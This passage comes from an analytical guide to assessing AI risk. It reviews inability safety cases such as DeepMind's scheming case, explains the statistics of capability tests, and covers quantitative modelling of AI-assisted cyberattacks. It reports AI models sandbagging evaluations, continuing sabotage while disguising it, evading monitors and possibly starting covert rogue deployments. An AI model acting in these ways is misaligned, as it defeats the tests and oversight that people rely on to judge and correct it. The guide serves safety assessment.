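For most purposes, testers could combine real and simulated internet access. They could let an agent download real tools through a monitored gateway, redirect its posts and uploads to an imitation site, and have someone ready to stop the run. The agent would keep most of the help that the internet gives an attacker but lose most of its ways to reach people outside the test. This setup would still miss attacks that depend on how real people respond, such as one that needs a tired maintainer to approve a suspicious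 change.

A test result applies to the access the agent had during the test, so an assessor should record the network connection, tools, credentials, computing budget and filters along with the score. If an agent fails to complete an attack without internet access, the result is weak evidence about what it could do once a customer connects it.

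## Ruling out a pathway because a capability is missing

When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, an assessor may want to stop analyzing any pathway that depends on that skill. This is an *inability argument*, which concludes that the system cannot complete a pathway because it lacks a capability the pathway requires. Developers like such arguments because they hold regardless of the model's propensities. It is usually easier to show that a model would fail at something than that it would never try.

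The logic is valid, but either premise can be false, because the pathway may not require the capability or the system may have it after all. Suppose a company argues that nobody could use its writing assistant for telephone fraud because the assistant cannot speak. A fraudster could read its script aloud or connect the assistant to a speech program. Suppose the company also argues that the assistant cannot write convincing Portuguese because an employee asked it for three letters and all were clumsy. Someone who gave it a few good letters to imitate might get much better results.

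### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument was a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it was misaligned.

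According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause such harm. One is *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them. The other is *stealth*, the ability to act without its overseers noticing. Writing H for severe harm, A for enough awareness and S for enough stealth, the argument runs:

- If H, then both A and S.
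- Not A, or not S.
- Therefore, not H.

Lacking either capability is enough to rule out the pathway, so the argument could still hold if the assessment is wrong about one of them. This is true only if the pathway requires both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), examines the argument in detail. Six reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Each read the safety case alone before the group discussed it. They then drew up their own harm pathways, looked for counter-examples and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.

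The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for evidence that its system is safe. They judged the case by the standard for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment or meant it as research. They praised the company for being unusually open about its argument and its doubts.

### Pathways that need neither capability

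DeepMind required stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be equally good at hiding. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

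The CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss does not. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case concerned scheming. However, somebody could have caused the CrowdStrike outage deliberately, without exceptional stealth, by submitting the same update and calling it a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues worked out four types of pathway:

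| Pathway | Other abilities the model needs | Need for awareness or stealth |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety software, and a later model exploits the gap | Writing plausible code | Awareness probably; stealth generally not, because people cannot check so much code |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Acting on its own | Neither |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Writing and changing code, and more for the worst outcomes | Some of both, but the software around the model can supply part |
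| An employee mistakenly gives an agent too much access | Coding or cybersecurity skills | Neither, though both would help |

In one example of the last pathway, an engineer has a coding agent change the settings of a cloud service, and the agent mistakenly makes an outage more likely. The agent writes a plausible summary, the automated tests pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the error. An ordinary change in traffic then sets off a chain of failures that affects payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible unless the company adds further protections, but that is their judgement rather than a measured rate.

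The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either limit its claim to severe harm *through scheming*, which would exclude accidents like this, or add arguments for the other pathways. The narrower claim would still have a problem, because a deployment can supply a capability the model lacks. The prompt may tell the model where it is running, and stored memory may carry details from one session to the next. A model can also combine actions that each look harmless, so no single step alerts a monitor. The reviewers divided a realistic deployment into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind tested only the language model.

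How much stealth a model needs also depends on how closely people watch it. If a team switches off a monitor to save time, a clumsy model may do what previously required a skilled one. The inability argument can therefore fail even if the model hasn't changed.

### What the tests measured

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same basic design, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct awareness tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail them by giving up too soon or using its tools badly.

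The reviewers thought only two of the stealth tests were informative. In one, the model had to hide evidence of what it had done, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. The results of a third test were evidence against DeepMind's conclusion, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time.

Barrett and colleagues weighed each result by asking how much more likely it would be if the model lacked the capability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacked the awareness and stealth that would matter in real use.

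### No successes in 300 attempts

Even with a perfectly relevant test, a run of failures cannot show that a model's success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, 300 straight failures therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

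At a success rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes. If *n* attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate (95% confidence) | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,590 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
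| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Whether 300 failed attempts are enough depends on how often people will use the system and how bad one success would be. For a prank that wastes ten minutes of someone's time, a 1% ceiling may be fine. For systems that could cause severe harm, the reviewers say engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the shortcut, testers would need about three billion failed attempts, which is one reason the reviewers doubt that outside testing alone can ever be enough.

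The attempts are also rarely independent. Testers often reach 300 by running 30 tasks ten times each, and an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, as METR saw with GPT-5. If the ten runs of each task always had the same outcome, the 300 attempts would contain only 30 independent results, and the ceiling would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

### Failures that understate the model's ability

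The 1% ceiling, like any test result, applies only to the set-up that produced it. Someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of the same model, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*, but they cannot know how much they have missed.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a test's set-up can matter. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model did not go "rogue" when testers gave it a research task. When they started it partway through a task in which earlier steps had moved towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often disguised what it was doing. These tests measured propensity more than ability, but an assessor who had seen only the first set of results would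 have underestimated both.

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes an early demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model answered 99% of multiplication questions correctly when a low score would have led to it losing its mathematical ability, but only 34% when a high score would have led to that loss. Asking more questions in the second case would have made the 34% estimate more precise, but it would still have understated what the model could do.

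A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested, or at least that a good result would have unwelcome consequences. Apollo Research calls the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". Apollo did not instruct models to misbehave, but it still found covert behaviour, including sandbagging, across a group of 2025 models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a possible flaw in its case, but the reviewers found no measures to detect or prevent it.

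Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers initially put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 20%. A model without the capability fails every attempt. A model that has it and tries its best has a 5% chance of failing every attempt. If every attempt fails, the chance that the model has the capability drops to about 1%. Now suppose there is an even chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose. The same failures would then lower the chance only to about 12%, and running ten times as many attempts would barely lower it further.

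Tests for stealth and situational awareness are especially vulnerable to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model needs some of both capabilities to sandbag without getting caught, so the models that have them are the most likely to defeat the tests.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report depends heavily on a claim of this kind. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. According to Zvi, the evidence is that the models did badly in tests of four skills: reasoning without leaving a visible trace, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

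Much of the report's other reasoning about misalignment uses this claim. Anthropic treats not having seen its models secretly work against it as evidence that they are not doing so. That inference is reasonable if the models are bad at hiding, but if they are good at it, Anthropic would expect to see nothing whether or not they were working against it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about the level of covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail. It also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a more capable system it uses internally, than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based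 tests no longer detect improvements.

Tests that no longer register improvements cannot show that a model is still below a dangerous level of capability. METR had already raised a similar problem with another part of Anthropic's February report, on whether AI could automate research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk, because the tests could no longer measure the models' improvement and the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

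Zvi thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but finds the evidence unconvincing, because it comes from tests that a covertly capable model might recognise. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, given how long it took to discover that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Those models were not hiding, so the delay mainly shows that monitoring was poor. But it still weakens the argument, because a model needs less skill to escape notice when monitoring is poor.

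Some harmful reasoning might be too quick to leave a trace. In an October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models improve.

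### Before accepting the argument

An assessor should first make the claim specific enough to disprove, by stating which version of the model, with which tools and permissions, could not cause which harm. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had to define severe harm themselves, and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They advise reviewers to work out their own pathways to harm before comparing them with the developer's, so that the developer's list does not limit what they look for.

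For each capability that the argument treats as necessary, the assessor should ask what else could supply it, such as a person, another program, a stolen password or information in the prompt. The developer should also explain:

- how many of the failed attempts were independent, and how many attempts the system will get in use;
- what testers did to draw out the model's best performance, and how they checked for sandbagging;
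- whether the tests included the tools, memory and monitoring that the system will have in use.

It also helps to give the test to people or models known to have the capability. If they fail too, the test is too hard or measures something else, and failure by the model being assessed is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. DeepMind compared its model with people, but acknowledged that it had few participants and that their results were noisy.

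If the answers are poor, the pathway should stay on the list, but the failed tests can count as evidence that it is less likely.

An argument that passes these checks also needs an expiry date, because developers are trying to add many of the abilities it assumes are missing. An agent that understands its situation is more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks that models can finish more than doubles in that time.

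The assessor should therefore reopen the argument, even months before it expires, after events such as a model update, a jump in test scores, new tools or permissions, a wider group of users, weaker monitoring, or an incident in which harm occurred without the supposedly necessary capability. Comparing a new model with an older one is quicker than starting again, but any faults in the old argument carry over to the new one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate to low.

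Outside findings can also give assessors reason to revisit an argument that a capability is missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. An assessor can therefore no longer assume that agents inside these companies are unable to start one, although starting one is much easier than keeping it hidden or causing severe harm with it. DeepMind's 2025 argument needs new evidence before anyone applies it to Google's newer models.

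## Estimating how likely and how severe a pathway is

An assessor who cannot rule out a pathway has to estimate, mostly by judgement, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Wisakanto and colleagues have the assessor place each pathway at one of six broad levels of severity and one of nine broad levels of likelihood. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI have specialists put a number and a range on every part of a pathway, first without AI and then with it. This takes far more work, but it shows which parts of the pathway AI changes.

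### Severity, likelihood and risk level

The severity scale covers several kinds of harm so that an assessor can compare, for example, deaths with job losses. The table shows the lowest figure for each level, as published.

| Severity | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A $20 million theft |
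| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

The steps between levels get larger towards the top. Level 2 starts at 20 times as many deaths as level 1, and level 6 at about 140 times as many as level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this spacing because AI's effects can cascade from a local incident to a global one. To place a harm on the scale, an assessor can use similar past events, a simulation, or a rough calculation such as the number of users multiplied by the loss to each.

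Two of the published figures look like mistakes. At most levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage and about 300 people out of work. By that pattern, level 4 should start at $400 billion instead of $40 billion, and level 5 should start at about a billion people out of work instead of 15,000, which is lower than the figure for level 3. One of the researchers' examples of a level 4 harm, with losses of $500 billion, also fits the higher dollar figure. A $100 billion loss counts as level 4 under the printed threshold but level 3 under the corrected one.

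On the likelihood scale, level 8 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty. Each level down covers probabilities ten times lower, ending at level 1, which covers 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. A second table combines the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood level | Lowest probability | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
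|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

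No level covers probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. For a likelihood in this gap, rounding up to level 1 is safer than rounding down. The gap matters most for the worst harms. If a pathway has a 1 in a billion chance of killing 500 million people, its risk level is 6 when the assessor rounds up and 0 when they round down.

Some of the everyday examples are also listed at the wrong likelihood level. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, which belongs at level 4, but the example appears at level 6. The examples of a straight flush and four of a kind in poker are swapped. Assessors should use the odds and ignore the examples.

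Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system could help somebody cause a hospital outage costing $500 million, which is severity level 2. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. If the assessor puts these at 0.9, 0.02 and 0.05 for the coming year, the result is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. This is likelihood level 5, so the risk level is 3. If the system then gets wider network access, the last probability might rise to 0.5. The overall probability would then be 0.009, the likelihood level 6 and the risk level 4.

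A small change in an estimate can move it into a different band, while a much larger change can leave it in the same one. The first estimate is near the top of its band, so raising the chance of misuse from 2% to 2.3% would also produce risk level 4, whereas cutting it to 0.3% would leave the risk level at 3. An outage costing $6 billion would have the same severity level as one costing $500 million. The risk level also depends on the period covered, because a yearly probability of 0.0009 adds up to about 0.0045 over five years, which again gives risk level 4. An assessor can therefore compare two systems only if the estimates cover the same length of time.

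One pathway can also have several outcomes. If the outage could in rare cases kill 700 patients, the assessor can enter that outcome separately, with severity 3 and a lower likelihood.

The risk levels roughly follow expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). The seven combinations at risk level 4 correspond to between 0.01 and 0.4 expected deaths, calculated from the bottom of each band. The table is less useful at the top, where a 1 in 10 chance of 3.5 million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 500 million deaths are both rated level 9.

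When a team does the assessment, its members first make independent estimates. They then compare their reasoning wherever they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimating a risk, but a larger team is more likely to include a pessimist, so its results tend to be higher. Each entry also records the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them. *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* describes a spreadsheet that looks up the risk level and stores this reasoning with it. The November 2024 version is an early test release, so users should check its scales for the same errors.

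### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four factors:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An overlapping group, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. It has six steps:

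1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, and the researchers kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the probability of success into the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. The result is the *baseline risk*.
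4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor. The researchers used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Have experts estimate each factor again for AI systems of increasing ability.
6. Combine the estimates, and the uncertainty in each, in a simulation.

The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
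| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.036 | 0.084 | × 2.33 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million | × 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $3.6 million | $15.1 million | × 4.2 |

The uplift is $11.5 million a year. With 1.2 times as many attackers each making 1.5 times as many attempts, attacks become 1.8 times as frequent, and each is 2.33 times as likely to succeed. Because these factors multiply, the researchers use their logarithms, which add, to calculate each factor's share of the increase. By this measure, the higher success rate accounts for 59%, the extra attempts for 28% and the extra attackers for 13%.

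The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as in an event tree. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network (0.3), then take over more machines (0.4), and then lock the data before anyone reacts (0.3). The probability of completing all three steps is 0.036. If AI raises only the first probability, to 0.7, the total becomes 0.084.

This breakdown helps an assessor find the pathway's bottlenecks. Making a stage certain to succeed can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by the stage's current probability. Perfect AI help would raise the total by only 11% if the stage already works 90% of the time, but would more than triple it if the stage works 30% of the time. The researchers therefore did not ask experts how AI would change stages with a baseline success rate of 85% or more.

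Good baseline figures are hard to find because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues combined figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had a specialist review each scenario. Most of the figures came from the previous two or three years, before attackers widely used AI. Finding a baseline without AI's influence will get harder, because newer statistics include attacks in which AI helped.

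### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues asked experts to link AI models' test scores to an attacker's chance of success. They used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five from each.

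For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve that task and any easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. They estimated how likely attackers with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage. An expert might answer 35% for a model that can solve only the easiest task and 70% for one that can solve the hardest. When a developer releases a new model, the assessor can find its score and look up the matching estimate without interviewing the experts again. The assessor can also use the estimates as forecasts for models that don't exist yet.

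Linking a score to a probability is still entirely a matter of judgement. Neither benchmark tests social skills, for example, although some of the attacks depend on deceiving people. AI models also don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to approximate when a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

The experts followed a version of the Delphi method, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They did not have to agree. For each question, an expert gave, in this order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lay in the range. Research on such interviews suggests that asking in this order reduces overconfidence.

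The researchers fitted a probability curve to each set of answers. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as damage, the average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6, where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the fitted curve. If damage could range from $1 million to $21 million, with a best guess of $5 million, the average is $7 million, which is above the best guess because a very damaging attack is possible.

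A *Monte Carlo simulation* estimates how uncertainty in the factors affects the total. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each round uses only one expert's answers, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers at one stage probably expects it to help at others.

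Multiplying the extremes would exaggerate the uncertainty, because independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. Suppose each of the four factors could be half or double its best guess. Multiplying all the low values, then all the high values, gives a range from a sixteenth of the central estimate to sixteen times it. A simulation would give a range of about a quarter to four times the central estimate, or roughly $4 million to $60 million a year for the invented attack with AI.

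This range covers uncertainty about the yearly average but not random variation from year to year. With 20 attempts a year and a 3.6% success rate, all 20 would fail in nearly half of years, even if the $3.6 million average were exactly right.

### Results for nine cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability: the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 models raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can collect information about targets and write a personal message to each. The hypothetical model generally raised the risk much further.

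Depending on the scenario, the increases came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, making attacks more likely to succeed or making each success more damaging. Extra attempts per attacker were never the main cause, partly because frequent attacks need more infrastructure and attract police attention. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. It tended to help most with the stages of getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied widely.

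The 2025 models appeared to reduce the expected damage in two scenarios: espionage by the most capable state hackers, and ransomware attacks on large companies, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. The estimates reflected a concern that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

The method also contributed to the apparent fall, because the estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. In the damage example, cutting the top of the range from $21 million to $9 million would lower the average from $7 million to $5 million without changing the best guess. So these two results are poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

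The calculations assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. An assessor could correct for the first by including a factor for the chance that attackers get past the model's safeguards.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and consider the results more suitable for comparing priorities. The results for the 2025 models are also old. The best of those models solved 55% of Cybench, and models have since completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The results for the hypothetical model may now be a better guide to what attackers can do.

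### Language models as estimators

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers asked each of them for up to 50 estimates, in two rounds. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

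The researchers also had the language model estimate the same scenario as the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was more than ten times the language model's.

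Nobody knows whether the language model's estimates or the human experts' are closer to the truth, but both had visible faults. The language model sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, although in the question that system could do everything the weaker one could. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

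The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model. A second round of estimates, which usually helps people, did not improve the language model's answers. An assessor could reasonably use a language model to produce first estimates and find the factors that matter most, then ask people about those factors. Estimates of quantities need the most checking, since the language model and the experts differed most on them.

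### A test with falsified estimates

Reviewing finished estimates takes a specialist less effort than producing new ones, but the reviewer may just accept the numbers given. To test this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities for one scenario, rewrote the explanations to match, and sent all twelve estimates and their explanations to a cybersecurity expert.

| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
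|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this stage to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three in the right direction. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person. The researchers had also warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which an ordinary reviewer isn't told. Two of the objections were mild, given that the researchers had raised one estimate by 35 percentage points and the other by 20.

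The falsified numbers also show why a reviewer has to check each stage separately, since large mistakes can still produce a plausible total. The original estimates for these stages multiply to 0.32 and the false ones to 0.19. The total fell by only about 40%, because two of the errors raised it and the third lowered it.

### Looking for bottlenecks by cost

A stage of a cyberattack may hold attackers back because it takes months of skilled work, even if it usually succeeds. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much AI reduces the resources each stage requires. They are mainly concerned that AI could let attackers with little money do what only well-funded attackers can do now.

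The Google DeepMind researchers compare their approach to measuring inflation. They track the resources needed for a fixed set of attacks, as an economist tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods. To choose the attacks, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of security incidents, and settled on seven types. They then used incident records and interviews to find the stages that take the most resources. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The last steps are to test an AI model on those stages and estimate how much time, skill or effort it would save.

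Suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 60 to find a weakness, 25 to write code that exploits it, 10 to sort the stolen data and 5 to send emails. If AI handles the emails instantly, the attacker saves 5% of the time. If it instead cuts the search from 60 hours to 6, the whole attack takes 46 hours, and the attacker can carry out about twice as many in the same time. Writing the code then takes more than half of those 46 hours, making it the main bottleneck. An assessor has to repeat the analysis whenever AI removes a bottleneck, because the next improvement that matters may be in a different skill.

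Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. That conclusion is out of date, but their finding that tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other stages of an attack may still be useful. The neglected stages where AI could help include researching a target, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network.

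Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because every kind of risk has them, whereas a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit. They accept that cost gives a simpler idea of uplift and see the two approaches as complementary. An assessor can combine them by using cost to estimate the number of attempts. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt by a third, an attacker with a fixed budget can make three attempts instead of two, as in the invented example. This calculation would overstate the increase if something other than money, such as fear of arrest, limits the attacker.

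### How far to trust the numbers

An estimate of $15.1 million a year looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues reply that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If they predict a tenfold increase in damage and recorded losses stay flat, they know they have to revise the calculation. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for using numbers, as long as the range always accompanies the central figure, because someone who reads only "$15.1 million" would not know that the true average could be $4 million.

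Wisakanto and colleagues use bands, which avoid most of the false precision but create sudden jumps between levels. Their method also covers harms without an attacker, such as biased diagnoses. SaferAI's researchers do not claim that their own method works for job losses or bias, and they note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. An assessor with a long list could use bands for every pathway and save the detailed calculation for the few whose risk level might change a decision.

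Like Anthropic's task-based tests, a benchmark can stop showing improvement, so the researchers chose two that were still hard in 2025. They can replace a benchmark, but the experts then have to make new estimates. Until they do, an assessor should treat the estimate for a perfect score as a minimum. Poor elicitation or sandbagging would also make every estimate that depends on the score too low.

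Nine volunteers are also a small basis for estimates that could affect many people. If experts judged their own uncertainty well, those furthest from the group's average would usually give the widest ranges. Some did, but for others there was almost no relationship. The whole group could also be wrong in the same direction. Publishing each expert's reasons helps, because outsiders can see where they disagree.

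Controlled trials like the one with beginners in Cambridge would be better evidence than expert judgement, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state hackers attacking a government. Trials also measure only existing models. Estimates for the most capable attackers and for future AI will therefore still need expert judgement, and they should have the widest uncertainty ranges.

The most serious weakness is the treatment of rare disasters. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion, so the average is about $11 million. An expert who thinks of a typical attack will answer $1 million, and the estimated risk will be about eleven times too low. The simulation would not correct this, because it only varies the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend estimating extreme cases separately. An assessor can already do this with the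 bands by entering the rare disaster as its own outcome. Decision makers may also want to know how likely losses are to exceed a certain amount, which an average does not show.

The method also has trouble with new kinds of attack. If nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. The expert then has to guess how many people would try the attack, with no history to start from. The nine scenarios are mostly familiar attacks. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that new ones will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next year.

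Nobody has yet checked either method's estimates against later events. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and then compare them with the results. They also suggest using security companies' records, but AI and attackers' behaviour are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a trend. One of their calculations predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, there will be many more ransomware attacks per attacker that both lock and steal data. This prediction offers a clear test because security companies that track these attacks should be able to see an increase of that size.

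## Combining several sources

Suppose an attacker wants an AI agent to break into a company's network. The agent has to plan the attack, know how the company's software can fail, and have a way to reach the network. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three sources of risk (planning, knowledge and access) is sufficient with probability 0.1 when it is low and 0.8 when it is high. If all three start low, raising any one of them adds 0.007 to the probability of a break-in. An assessor who scored the sources one by one and added the scores would expect raising all three to add 0.021, but it adds 0.511, about 24 times as much.

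### All of them, or any one

If a harm pathway needs every one of its steps, the assessor multiplies their probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If several routes lead to the same harm and one is enough, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that each route fails, and subtracts the result from 1:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

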